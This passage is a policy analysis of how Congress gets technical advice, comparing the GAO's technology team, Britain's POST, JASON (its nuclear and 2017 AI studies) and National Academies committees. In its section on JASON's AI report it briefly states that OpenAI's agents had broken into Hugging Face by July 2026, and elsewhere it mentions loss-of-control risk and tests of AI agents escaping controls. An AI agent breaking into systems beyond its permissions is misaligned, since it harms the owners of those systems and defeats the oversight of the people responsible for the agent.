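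The years that followed gave little support to the duplication argument. Congress turned to the National Academies more often for a while, but soon went back to using them about as much as before. The GAO did not publish its first technology assessment, on the use of biometrics at borders, until 2002. By April 2020 it had published 16, about as many as OTA had once completed in a year. Other agencies could have done OTA's work, but for most of that time Congress did not pay them to do much of it.

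Members of Congress had used some of the office's work, including a study of lie detectors that preceded a law restricting their use. But a report that influenced one law did not give the rest of Congress a reason to defend the office.

### The GAO's technology team

In 2019 the GAO created a team for Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. The team grew from 49 people to 129 by July 2022, according to the GAO (2022). By April 2023 it had 150, about as many as OTA's permanent staff. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023), published that month, described how OTA's fate had influenced the team's design.

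The GAO reported that the team had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers by March 2025, and had given Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024 alone. The team published full assessments at about a third of OTA's rate, but it also audits federal science programmes and advises on engineering costs. The explainers and consultations partly address the old complaint about slowness. Like OTA's briefings, the consultations are usually private.

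*Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Orice Williams Brown, 2026) lists 44 technology assessments that the GAO had published or begun since 2019. Eight have AI in their titles. Four of these cover AI in drug development, medical diagnosis, other medical services and the prediction of natural hazards. Three cover generative AI, with one each on how developers train it, its commercial development and its effects on people and the environment. The eighth covers AI and computer security.

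None of the titles mentions loss of control or superintelligence, the subjects that dominated the private briefings of 2026, though the reports may still cover them. The gap is unsurprising, since the GAO devoted 96% of its audit and research effort in the 2025 budget year to work that Congress had requested or required by law, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*. If no committee asks these in-house experts about superintelligence, members will go on hearing about it mainly from companies and campaigners.

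The team's future size is uncertain because the whole agency is shrinking. Brown, the GAO's acting head, told senators in April 2026 that her budget request would support 3,210 full-time posts, about 10% fewer than in 2024. The agency planned to fill only essential vacancies. In May the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a much deeper cut. *Legislative Branch*, a summary by the committee's Democrats, who opposed the bill, put the loss at more than 1,000 jobs. These figures cover the whole GAO, so the technology team might lose more or less than its share.

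### Britain's smaller office

The UK Parliament chose a cheaper design. Its Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology began in 1989 with outside donations, and Parliament took over its funding in 1993. MPs, peers and outside scientists sit on its board. The office is best known for briefing notes of about four pages, which advisers and visiting doctoral students write after interviewing specialists. Outside experts review each note before publication, and the notes describe the evidence and options without recommending a policy.

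A busy MP can read such a note before a debate, which was seldom true of an OTA report. But the format leaves no room for an investigation as deep as Carter's, and the office lacks OTA's legal right to demand information from government departments. It has survived three changes of governing party, possibly because it costs little and seldom challenges a large government programme.

### Whether legislators want their own experts

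Legislators and their staff tend to support in-house research when researchers ask about it. For *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, Ashtari, Abbasi and Barnert (2023) interviewed 24 people about how California's legislature uses evidence on health policy. Only three were legislators. Most of the others were aides or legislative researchers, and three worked outside the legislature. The reform they supported most widely was an independent, impartial research body.

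The same interviews give reasons to doubt that such a body would change many votes. Interviewees said political calculation often outweighed research, especially on divisive subjects, and party leaders pressed members to vote with the party regardless of the evidence. One distrusted the state's existing research offices because their heads answered to the majority's leaders: "Just saying you're non-partisan doesn't make you non-partisan." The legislature had also abolished one of its research offices during a budget crisis, after which, an interviewee said, the people with subject expertise "were the lobbyists".

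Congressional staff want to talk to experts as well as read reports. The National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that advises on government, studied Congress's needs in 2019. It found unmet demand for experts who could give personal advice and, if a member wished, a firm recommendation, according to the American Institute of Physics. Interviewees also asked for a standing list of specialists, because each office relied on its own contacts. These requests suggest that in-house advisers would add to private briefings rather than replace them. A shared list could still reduce agenda capture, since an office would no longer depend on whoever asked for a meeting.

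### Proposals to revive the office

Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen OTA by giving it money and appointing a new board. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. Takano (2024), a House Democrat from California, asked for the same sum again. Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reported that 34 House Democrats signed another request in May 2025, and that Takano's office later said it hoped to reintroduce a bill before the current Congress ended.

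Other reformers would build on what exists. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's draft *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would give the GAO's technology team, which now depends on report language and yearly budgets, a permanent basis in law. The commission's companion draft, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026*, would create a science and technology adviser for Congress. Both drafts resemble the National Academy of Public Administration's 2019 recommendations. In July 2026 the commission was still inviting members to sponsor the Tech FUTURES Act.

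The 2019 study did not assess whether to bring back OTA. Michael McCord, who served on its panel, told Congress that reopening the office would not be a terrible idea, but that members had declined to do so for some 25 years and might not keep it going. Many conservatives still doubt that OTA's model worked, according to the R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress*. Only Democrats signed the 2025 request. If Bimber was right about why OTA stayed neutral, an office revived by Democrats alone would start without the bipartisan support that had kept OTA neutral.

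## JASON: independent scientists advising in confidence

Some people argue that the best advice on hard technical questions comes from leading scientists outside government who hold security clearances and choose their own colleagues. Their model is JASON, which a group of American physicists founded in 1960. Scientists who keep their university jobs and advise the government for a few weeks a year lose less if the government stops paying for their advice than the staff of the Office of Technology Assessment did when Congress stopped funding it and it closed.

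Finkbeiner (2011) argued in *JASON past, present, and future* that a government wanting advice free of self-interest needs an adviser "independent enough to divorce you". Officials who had hired JASON gave her a hypothetical example in which an agency head wants a technology that turns out not to work. The agency's own advisory board is too polite to reject it and recommends more research. The head then turns to JASON, because giving its members an unworkable technology is "like throwing raw meat to a lion".

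### How JASON works

JASON's leaders invite new members, who can stay as long as they like unless asked to leave. Finkbeiner counted 30 to 40 members in 2011, all with top-secret clearances. A Pentagon notice of May 2026 put the number at about 70, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*.

Government agencies submit questions to JASON and pay for the studies. JASON accepts only specific questions that members can settle with technical arguments, and it declines to advise on policy. Members meet for about six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, where they listen to briefings, argue and write. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, has managed the contract and provided secure facilities. In 2004 members earned $850 a day, about a tenth of what they could have made as consultants to industry, so money was probably not why most of them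 joined.

The agency that pays for a study usually decides who else may read it. Between half and three quarters of JASON's studies were classified in 2011, and agencies can withhold the unclassified ones too. The Agriculture Department refused to release one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*.

JASON's clients are mainly executive agencies, so its findings reach legislators indirectly. Congress can order an agency to commission a study and send legislators the result. In 2018, for example, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed that JASON assess the country's whole approach to electronic warfare (Breaking Defense, 2018). Congress has occasionally refused to renew a programme's funding until JASON reviewed it. JASON members can also brief committees in private, and agencies can choose to release summaries to the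 public. Even when legislators choose the question, they may depend on an agency with a stake in the matter to give them the answer.

### The electronic barrier in Vietnam

In 1966 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, doubted that bombing North Vietnam was working and wanted to know whether technology could stop troops and supplies from reaching the South along the trails through Laos. JASON members and other scientists spent that summer on the problem. They concluded that the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on the North's ability to fight in the South, and they proposed a barrier instead. Aircraft would scatter small mines and listening devices over the trails, relay planes would pick up the signals, and bombers would attack the source of the noise. The scientists expected the barrier to cost about $800 million a year, and they expected that engineers would have to keep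 improving it as the enemy found ways round it.

McNamara set up a task force within weeks, and the system operated over Laos from late 1967 until the early 1970s. The bombing he had hoped to limit continued. In 1971 staff of a Senate subcommittee noted that the air force claimed to have destroyed far more trucks than American diplomats believed the North possessed. The following spring the North invaded with tanks. The barrier the scientists had designed failed to cut the supply route, but their criticism of the bombing has held up well.

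Congress had no part in the decision. Senators held hearings on the sensors in late 1970, four years after McNamara approved them. The study became widely known only in 1971, through the leaked Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war.

JASON members also studied the use of nuclear weapons in Vietnam, though no agency had asked them to. According to POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, they were alarmed by war games and by a senior officer's remark that it might be good to "toss in a nuke from time to time". In 1967 four members concluded that using the weapons would do the United States more harm than good. The government kept their paper secret for more than 30 years.

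### Nuclear testing and the test ban

By 1995 the United States had gone three years without a nuclear test, and the Clinton administration was negotiating a worldwide ban. The Energy Department asked JASON whether the country's weapons would stay reliable without tests, and whether very small tests would help. That August, a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell reported that it had high confidence in the weapons the government planned to keep and thought very small tests would add little.

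Days later Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small. He signed the treaty in 1996. Finkbeiner credits JASON with making this possible. But Clinton's announcement cited assurances from the heads of the weapons laboratories, so he was not relying on JASON alone.

Senators could consult the panel's public summary when they debated the treaty in 1999. They also heard from the laboratory heads, who would not promise that experiments and computer models could replace tests indefinitely. The Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with only four Republicans in favour. The panel's advice suited the president's policy, but it had much less effect on a Senate that voted largely by party.

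Drell's panel appears to have been right, since for decades afterward officials kept certifying the weapons without explosive tests. But outsiders cannot check the secret evidence behind those certifications, and much of the independent reassurance has come from JASON itself.

### How long plutonium cores last

A pit is the plutonium core that starts a nuclear explosion. The plutonium's radioactive decay slowly damages its structure. The government can put off building an expensive factory to make replacements if pits last a century, but not if they last only 50 years.

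Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group, asked Senator Jeff Bingaman to require an independent review of the question, and he added that requirement to the 2004 defence act. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons, then hired JASON to check research by the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories.

*Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007), the public version of the 2006 study, describes three kinds of evidence. The laboratories had records of old underground tests that used pits of various ages. They had also measured old plutonium and samples they had spiked with a fast-decaying form of the metal to speed up ageing. They had also run computer simulations of explosions with aged pits.

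The laboratories used this evidence to estimate a pit's lifetime by comparing its margin with the uncertainty. The margin is how much more energy a weapon's first stage should produce than is needed to set off the second. The uncertainty is how far that estimate could be wrong. A pit reaches the end of its life when ageing has reduced the margin to the size of the uncertainty.

If a weapon's margin starts at 10 units and falls by 0.05 a year while the uncertainty stays at 4, its lifetime is (10 − 4) ÷ 0.05, or 120 years. With an uncertainty of 9, the lifetime is only 20 years, although the plutonium ages at the same rate. A short lifetime may therefore mean that the weapon had too little margin when it was new, which engineers can often correct without replacing the pit.

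JASON judged that most types of weapon had minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years, and that the others had clear remedies. The laboratories had more cautiously estimated a minimum of 85 years for most pits, according to the NNSA. JASON's finding greatly reduced the pressure to make new pits in large numbers, according to Scientific American's *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.’s Nuclear Arsenal*. The American Physical Society noted that the finding also cast doubt on the Bush administration's plan for a new warhead. Congress later stopped funding that warhead, and Finkbeiner thought a JASON study had helped to end it.

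In 2018 a Senate committee asked for a new study estimating the minimum and likely lifetimes of plutonium pits, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US plutonium pit production plans fail to satisfy Congress; further studies underway* (2018). It received a three-page letter with neither estimate. The NNSA (2020) explained to a Senate subcommittee that the request was too broad for one summer. The NNSA, JASON and committee staff had agreed to start with a letter and decide later whether a full study was necessary.

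| | 2006 study | 2019 letter | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of the pits | Most types good for over 100 years | No "impending issues", but too little research to be sure | Ageing slowly, with no doubt about present performance |
| Making new pits | Not among the questions | Restart "as expeditiously as possible" | Build capacity that "may be needed" |
| What the public received | A shortened report | The letter, without its secret appendix | A two-page summary |

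JASON had some reason to worry more in 2019. Experiments had begun to detect changes in old plutonium, and members feared that the computer models might not be valid for aged pits. A factory would also take years to build. But the letter does not compare the cost of building early with the risk of waiting, so its call for new pits looks more like policy advice than a technical finding. The Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production* (2020) called the letter "conclusory". Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (2026) reports that the NNSA used the letter to help justify its plan to make at least 80 pits a year.

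Congress ordered the full study in its spending law for 2024, and JASON finished it in March 2026. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) reported that the observed ageing did "not call into question present weapons performance". This undercut the NNSA's claim that it urgently needed new pits because the old ones were ageing. In July the agency released JASON's unclassified summary with all the findings blacked out. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* objected that JASON's two previous analyses had come with public summaries. The NNSA withheld the full report but released the blacked-out text on 7 August in response to freedom of information requests, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026).

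### The 2017 report on AI

In 2016 the Pentagon's research office told JASON that the military needed a science of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It asked whether the necessary breakthroughs had happened and whether people could trust AGI systems to behave correctly.

Members heard 17 speakers over three days that summer. Nine came from universities, seven from government, and one, Peter Norvig of Google, from industry. An official at the office that commissioned the study arranged the briefings. The speakers included Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who would warn senators about catastrophic risk in 2023.

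The Pentagon released the result, JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Members explained how deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data, had transformed AI since about 2010. They saw "no present signs" of a similar revolution in AGI, and thought the new methods "may impact AGI only modestly". They advised the Pentagon to spend little on AGI and put more into AI that helps people do their work.

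JASON also dismissed public fears about AI. The physicist Stephen Hawking had warned that full AI could end the human race, and Elon Musk had called AI the "biggest existential threat". Members wrote that such claims seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. They quoted a panel of AI researchers who had found no machine with lasting goals of its own and thought one was unlikely to be developed soon. ITPro's headline, *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*, went further than JASON had, because JASON's description of the state of research in 2016 could not rule out a danger from later systems.

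JASON's forecast that deep learning would contribute little to AGI was badly wrong. By December 2026 the most capable AI systems were general-purpose models built on deep networks. A single model could write software, solve open problems in mathematics and finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. People still disagree about whether to call this AGI.

JASON members considered a photograph of a street musician and said that no computer could yet discuss whether a passer-by would leave a tip. They added that deep learning might one day manage it with enough data about human behaviour, but they did not include this possibility in their recommendations.

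JASON's account of expert opinion also became outdated. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research JASON cited to explain deep learning, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, as did the heads of leading AI companies. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so loss of control was no longer only a worry about the distant future. None of this proves that extinction is likely, and experts still disagree. But a legislator who relied on JASON in 2017 would have had little reason to prepare for such risks.

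Other judgements have lasted better. JASON called the methods for checking AI agents "immature", and they remain imperfect. Members also saw that only large organisations with huge data sets and computing power could do the leading research, which is partly why legislators now rely on a few companies for briefings. The members were inconsistent about driverless vehicles. They wrote in one chapter that policy was holding the cars back more than technology was, and in another that military versions would need at least a decade of difficult work.

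JASON told its sponsor, which wanted a science of AGI, that the field was not advancing quickly. Its members were therefore independent enough to disappoint the sponsor, but that did not make them good forecasters. The published report does not name its authors, so readers cannot tell how many of them knew the field well.

### Independence and its limits

JASON has risked its survival to keep control of its membership. In 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which supplied nearly half of JASON's budget, told the group to admit three particular people. JASON replied that the three did not meet its standards, and DARPA ended the relationship. A more senior Pentagon office took over the contract within months.

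In 2019 that office tried to drop JASON too. On 28 March, two days before the contract expired, officials cancelled the competition for a new one. They offered to pay for a single study instead, which would have left other agencies with no contract for commissioning their own. Mike Griffin, the under-secretary in charge, had refused to renew the sponsorship, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides*. A Pentagon spokeswoman said the change made economic sense, but Griffin's office would not discuss it with the Federation.

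Legislators played a large part in rescuing JASON. Jim Cooper, a Democrat who chaired a House defence subcommittee, raised the cancellation with the head of the NNSA at a public hearing, and she praised JASON's reports (Defense News, *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract*, 2019). Members of both parties then wrote to protest against the loss of "sober and sound advice" (Aftergood, *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs*, 2019). The NNSA meanwhile hired JASON under a $5 million deal (Defense Daily, *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year*).

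That December, Congress directed the Pentagon to restore the arrangement and expected the contract to be open to other agencies (U.S. Congress, *Conference report to Accompany S. 1790*, 2019). The Pentagon later requested no money for JASON, so the House added $3 million for overhead.

Bruce Bimber's theory that advisers stay neutral when they answer to rival employers also partly fits JASON. JASON had between five and ten sponsors in 2011, and when one withdrew, others had reason to save JASON. But each study usually has a single sponsor, and after the 2019 rescue JASON relied on the NNSA in the same months that it wrote the agency a letter about pits. There is no public evidence that this reliance influenced the letter. A reader could still reasonably give more weight to the 2006 and 2026 findings, which were less convenient for the agency.

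JASON chooses its own members, which protects it from political appointments but also lets a narrow group reproduce itself. By the time of Finkbeiner's 2006 history of the group, *The Jasons*, roughly 100 people had belonged, and 11 of them had won Nobel prizes. In 2011 only a tenth of the members were women and half were physicists. JASON also told sponsors that it could not usefully do social science. A panel like this could examine whether an AI model can escape its test environment, but it would be poorly equipped to predict the model's effects on wages or elections.

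Long-serving members can also end up partly checking their own earlier judgements. Drell, who led the 1995 study and had worked for arms control for decades, co-wrote the 2006 pit study with 12 others. Few people understood the subject as well as he did, but evidence that pits were failing would have weakened his earlier case for doing without nuclear tests.

Outsiders can do little to correct for any of this. JASON does not publicise its membership, and its meetings are closed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Secret History of the JASONs*. It does not formally track what becomes of its advice. Finkbeiner confirmed one success, a study that led the Pentagon to cancel an electric gun too big for a tank. Members believe they have saved the government billions of dollars in this way, but most of the studies that would prove or disprove this are secret, and the public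 ones may not be representative.

MITRE's latest contract to run JASON was due to expire on 27 August 2026. In May the Pentagon began looking for an organisation to take over, and said it would restrict the competition to research centres tied to universities or the government because it needed "unbiased research". It is unclear who won the contract.

Congress has already told the Pentagon to consult JASON on "existential and technologically-amplified threats", so it could ask for a study of frontier models without creating a new body. Legislators would probably have to require a public summary and a release date by law to read the findings promptly.

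## The National Academies: committees that deliberate in private and publish

Experts at the National Academies argue in private, and the Academies then publish the result with the experts' names on it. About 6,000 experts volunteer for the Academies' projects each year. JASON's experts also argue in private, but an agency that hires JASON can keep the findings from Congress, and JASON's 2017 report on AI did not name its authors. Supporters of the Academies' approach say it lets experts change their minds in private and still gives legislators a document they can check a briefing against.

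### How a consensus study works

In a consensus study, an appointed committee of experts deliberates in private and agrees on a report, which must pass outside review. Congress often starts a study by ordering an agency to hire the Academies, and agencies also commission studies on their own initiative. The Academies' staff and the sponsor agree on a "statement of task" that lists the study's questions, and a governing board can change or reject the statement. According to the National Academies' *Our Study Process*, sponsors have no control over a study once the task and budget are final. A sponsor that wants to steer the result therefore has to do so through the choice of questions.

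Staff collect nominations, and the president of the National Academy of Sciences approves a provisional committee. The public then has 20 days to comment on the members, according to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*. Members declare their interests in writing and discuss them in confidence at the first meeting.

The Academies distinguish conflicts of interest from points of view. A conflict is usually a financial interest that the study could directly affect, and a member who has one must leave the committee unless the Academies judge the conflict unavoidable and disclose it. Points of view are acceptable, and the Academies try to balance them. Under these rules, a major shareholder in an AI company normally could not serve on a study of AI regulation, but a scientist who has campaigned against superintelligence could, preferably alongside someone who disagrees.

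The committee hears outside speakers in public and then drafts its report in closed meetings. A member who cannot accept the result may write a dissent. Outside experts comment on the draft anonymously. The committee must answer their comments but need not accept them, and one or two independent monitors judge the answers.

As a last step, the Academies offer briefings to the sponsor and interested congressional staff around the day of release. Committee members usually present, and some of the briefings are private.

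| Stage | What outsiders can see | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Names and short biographies | The discussion of conflicts |
| Gathering evidence | Meetings with outside speakers, and the documents they submit | Secret or commercially confidential material |
| Drafting | A brief summary of each meeting, with attendance and topics | What each member said, and all drafts |
| Review | Reviewers' names, after release | Reviewers' comments, permanently |
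| Release | The final report, shortened if it contains secrets | Questions and answers in closed briefings |

Under the National Academies' review guidelines, nobody may disclose findings before the review is complete. This rule protects legislators from half-finished conclusions, but it also delays warnings. OTA's staff could brief a senator halfway through a study, while an Academies committee that found an urgent danger in a frontier model would have to get a report through review first.

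### Section 15 of the Federal Advisory Committee Act

Much of this procedure is a legal requirement. Groups that advise federal agencies must generally meet in public, but the Academies had long treated their committees as exempt. An animal protection group challenged this in court over a committee that had revised a guide to the care of laboratory animals, and in January 1997 a federal appeals court agreed with the group. Benowitz reported in *Suit Puts Focus On Advisory Panel Consensus-Building* that the case could open the committees' proceedings to public scrutiny. Congress responded with an amendment, which President Clinton signed on 17 December 1997.

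The amendment excluded the Academies' committees from the Act's definition of an advisory committee, retroactive to 1972. In return, Congress added Section 15, which the National Academy of Sciences' *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (1997) reproduces in full. It bars a federal agency from using advice it commissioned from an Academies committee unless the committee was free of government management or control and the Academies followed set rules. Those rules cover most of what the table above lists as visible to outsiders, including members' names, open evidence sessions, summaries of closed meetings and the final report.

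Section 15 leaves the Academies much discretion. They must make their "best efforts" to avoid undisclosed conflicts, but they decide whether a conflict is unavoidable and whether a committee is fairly balanced. Section 15 also restricts only agencies, so a senator may rely on any study, including one that a foundation paid for and that followed none of these rules. The Academies promise to use the same practices whoever pays, but only as a matter of their own policy.

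### Undisclosed interests

In *Conflicts of interest among committee members in the National Academies' genetically engineered crop study* (2017), Krimsky and Schwab tested how well the screening works. The Academies had published the crop study in May 2016, stating that the committee had found no conflicts among its 20 members. Krimsky and Schwab searched patents, journal disclosures, CVs and news articles from 2012 to 2016 and found that six members had financial conflicts. Five had received research funding from companies with a stake in the subject, and five held patents or patent applications on it, with four members in both groups.

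Krimsky and Schwab used a stricter test than the Academies. They counted shareholdings of any size and ties from the three years before the study began, while the Academies ignored shareholdings of $10,000 or less and asked about current interests. This explains some of the gap, but Krimsky and Schwab argued that an active patent also met the Academies' own standard.

The National Academies (2017) replied that all the members had complied with a "stringent, well-defined, and transparent" policy, and called it "unfair and disingenuous" to judge them by someone else's definition. They added that the committee had posted online the funding sources of hundreds of its references. They did not address the individual patents or grants. The critics also had ties to non-profits active in the field. Schwab worked for Food & Water Watch, a campaign group, and Krimsky sat unpaid on the board of another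 organization.

An undisclosed patent doesn't show that its owner slanted the report. The committee's findings didn't all favor the industry. It found no good evidence that these crops were riskier to eat than conventional ones, but it also found no sign that they had sped up the growth of national crop yields. In an earlier investigation, the Center for Science in the Public Interest, an advocacy group, examined 320 experts on 21 committees and found at least 56 with industry ties from the previous five years. Its project director conceded that it had no evidence of altered conclusions, according to Schmidt (2006), in *Research Issues*. He asked whether such ties make committees less bold, which is hard to tell while the drafts stay secret.

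Disclosing conflicts of interest is much easier than proving bias. In May 2017, within months of the crop dispute, the Academies began printing members' conflicts in the reports themselves and holding their own staff to the same policy, according to Taylor's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*. They adopted a new policy in September 2021. POGO, a watchdog group, said the new policy still let people with problematic interests serve, and argued that undisclosed conflicts had compromised a $1.2 million study of drug pricing that Congress had requested.

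More recent accusations have come from the other political side. In 2026 House Republicans alleged conflicts on a committee assessing how much climate change contributes to particular storms and heatwaves, citing members' involvement in climate lawsuits and money from environmentally minded foundations. *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Academies had already removed one member, a scientist who worked on climate litigation, on the day an oil industry blog criticised her. A study of AI would face objections of both kinds, since many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for AI companies or taken grants from philanthropies worried about extinction.

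### How private drafting produces public authority

In *Science on Stage*, Hilgartner (2000) compared expert advice to theatre. He studied three of the Academy's reports on diet and health. One was very influential, one lost most of its credibility, and the Academy cancelled the third before publication.

Hilgartner argued that the Academy's authority depends partly on controlling what the public sees. A committee's members may disagree for months, but the public receives one text written in a single voice. Because drafts and discussions stay confidential, critics have little material for a rival account. The Academy also publishes descriptions of how its committees work in private, which portray impersonal procedures and disinterested people. On this view, *Our Study Process* helps to persuade readers as well as inform them.

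In *Enter advisers, stage left, with facts* (2000), he warned that observers in the room may just push the sensitive conversations somewhere else. He thought all institutions need some control over information and choose between different ways of exercising it. He did not conclude that the reports were wrong or that the Academy should open every meeting. *Improving Scientific Advice to Government*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, went further in defence of privacy, arguing that reforms meant to increase transparency and reduce bias might be weakening expert panels.

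Hilgartner's argument gives legislators a reason to ask a briefer what the committee disagreed about. Agreement among 20 experts is more informative if they disagreed at first and were persuaded by evidence than if they settled on the vaguest sentence everyone could accept, but the published text may look the same in both cases.

Hilgartner also observed that critics attack advice by exposing what happened backstage. That happened in 2026 to a climate chapter, a reference guide rather than a consensus study, in a manual for judges that the Academies publish with the Federal Judicial Center. Pielke (2026) wrote in *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies* that over 40% of the chapter's text on extreme weather came, verbatim or nearly so, from a 2020 article whose lead author also worked for a law firm suing fossil fuel companies. The two people credited with the chapter had helped write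 that article, so they were partly reusing their own work. But if Pielke's count is right, judges had reason to want to know about the article's lead author, who was not credited on the chapter.

The Academies withdrew the chapter in August 2026 after criticism from President Trump and other Republicans, Scientific American reported. The withdrawal seems to conflict with the Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, which promises not to remove past reports that have passed review. Legislators can normally count on being able to go back and check an Academies report, but this case makes that less certain.

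### The 2025 report on AI and biosecurity

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of how AI could raise or reduce biological risks. The Defense Department and the National Academy of Sciences paid for it. The study committee included people with industry experience. One member, Patrick Boyle, had worked at the biotechnology company Ginkgo and advised a venture capital firm that invests in the field. His published biography disclosed both ties.

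The result was the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The committee judged that AI tools trained on biological data could help design relatively simple things, such as individual molecules, but that no existing tool could design a new virus from scratch. It named a shortage of good data as a main obstacle and noted that people would still have to make and test any design in a laboratory. One member, writing for The Connected Ideas Project, said the truth was "neither so dire nor so utopian" as people claimed.

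The committee proposed an "if-then" approach rather than blanket restrictions, as *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) explains. Officials would watch for particular developments and respond if they occurred. New collections of biological data were important to watch because they tend to appear before the AI abilities that depend on them.

The Academies published the report in March 2025, about 16 months after Biden's order, and announced it in a news release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025). The order had directed that the study go to executive branch officials, so Congress was a secondary audience. By the time the report came out, Biden had left office and Trump had revoked the order, but the report still treated it as part of the policy background.

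New research soon overtook part of the technical assessment. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that AI models had generated complete genomes for working viruses that infect bacteria. The result doesn't flatly contradict the committee, because these viruses cannot infect people and the researchers had started from a well-studied natural one. But a legislator who remembered only that AI could not design viruses would have been out of date within six months.

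A larger problem was the study's scope, which covered biological design tools and their training data. During 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to some of their general-purpose models because they could not rule out that the models would help people without expert training make biological weapons. Staff who wanted to know about that danger needed another source.

Other findings have lasted. The Congressional Research Service's 2026 report for members of Congress, *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, still noted that someone has to make and test an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it works. The if-then recommendation has also lasted because it did not depend on a forecast. Officials who followed it would have treated the 2025 viruses as a reason to reassess the risks. JASON's 2017 advice to spend little on artificial general intelligence included no similar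 provision in case it was wrong.

The Academies can work faster when Congress insists. In January 2026 it ordered an expedited study of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, and the committee's chair was due to present the findings publicly on 4 December, according to the National Academies' *Assessment of the Technical and Scientific Capabilities at NASA Goddard*. Eleven months is quick for a committee that has to be appointed, hear evidence and get its report through review, but it is too slow for negotiations like the 2026 Senate talks on an AI safety bill, which went from near agreement to deadlock in under three weeks.

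Two of the Academies' principles also make it harder to advise on AI. The Academies make only minor corrections to published reports, even if the science has changed, so updating one requires a new study. They also decline work for which there is too little evidence or which would require value judgements. A committee could assess tests of whether AI agents escape their controls. It might have to decline to estimate how likely superintelligence is to cause human extinction, and it would probably decline to say whether Congress should ban superintelligence.

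### The loss of federal work

The Academies ran deficits of $63 million in 2022 and $40 million in 2023, before Trump returned to office, according to *National Academies, staggering from Trump cuts, on brink of dramatic downsizing* (Wadman, 2025). In 2025 the National Research Council, which runs most of their studies, lost more than 50 federal contracts. It cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000 and merged five divisions into two centres.

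The council's spending fell 8%, from $205 million in 2024 to $189 million in 2025 (Zhang 2026, *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding*). That total understates the loss of advisory work, because spending on direct work, such as committee meetings and staff pay, fell by 14%, while grants and fellowships that mostly pass money to others rose by 12%. These figures measure spending, not new contracts, so they may not yet show the full effect. The National Academy of Sciences still reported a surplus of $3.6 million for the year, helped by higher membership dues, donations and a hiring freeze.

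The threat grew in July 2026, when Trump told officials to consider suspending or debarring the Academies, which would shut them out of new federal contracts and grants. The matter was unresolved in late September, according to Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies continues to test the suspension and debarment system* (2026). In August the Academies hired a lobbying firm led by Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator, to help them with Congress, although their value to Congress depends on their neutrality.

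Congress can order a study by law, but an agency usually has to sign the contract and pay. If the administration debarred the Academies, legislators might have to write an exception or find the money elsewhere. Even without debarment, the Academies have fewer staff and boards, so fewer people can start a study quickly. Randy Schekman, who chairs a current study, said staff shortages had affected even work that private donors mostly fund.

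Two of the bodies that Ron Packard expected to replace OTA, the Academies and the Government Accountability Office, are now shrinking. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. Zoe Lofgren, who has defended the Academies' climate work, has set out plans for the House Science Committee to restore federal science (Curwood and Doering, 2026, *A New Top Priority for House Democrats?*). Under Democrats, the committee could request more studies and investigate the cancelled contracts, but the agencies that sign the contracts will still answer to Trump.

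The Academies still advise Congress. In November 2026 they published *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed*, which contains recommendations, some of them for legislators, on the January 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport in Washington.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have tried a similar method internationally. After a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, they backed a review of the evidence on advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The first full International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each with contributions from about 100 experts.

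Like a consensus study, the International AI Safety Report has named authors who draft in private, take comments from outside reviewers and publish the result. It summarises research without recommending particular policies. For the first edition, about 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nominated experts to an advisory panel. The panel commented on drafts, but the writers had the final say. Legislators outside Britain therefore have some reason to regard the report as more than one government's view, although Britain supplied the staff who coordinated it.

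Section 15 does not apply to Bengio's report. The public had no formal period in which to object to the choice of writers, and the writers did not have to hear evidence in open meetings or publish summaries of closed ones. Bengio is also a prominent advocate of caution about AI. The Academies would call that a point of view and look for members to balance it. The report's writers did include experts who disagreed with one another, and they often described their disagreements openly. This makes the report less authoritative in Hilgartner's sense, but more useful to a legislator who wants to know which claims are in dispute.

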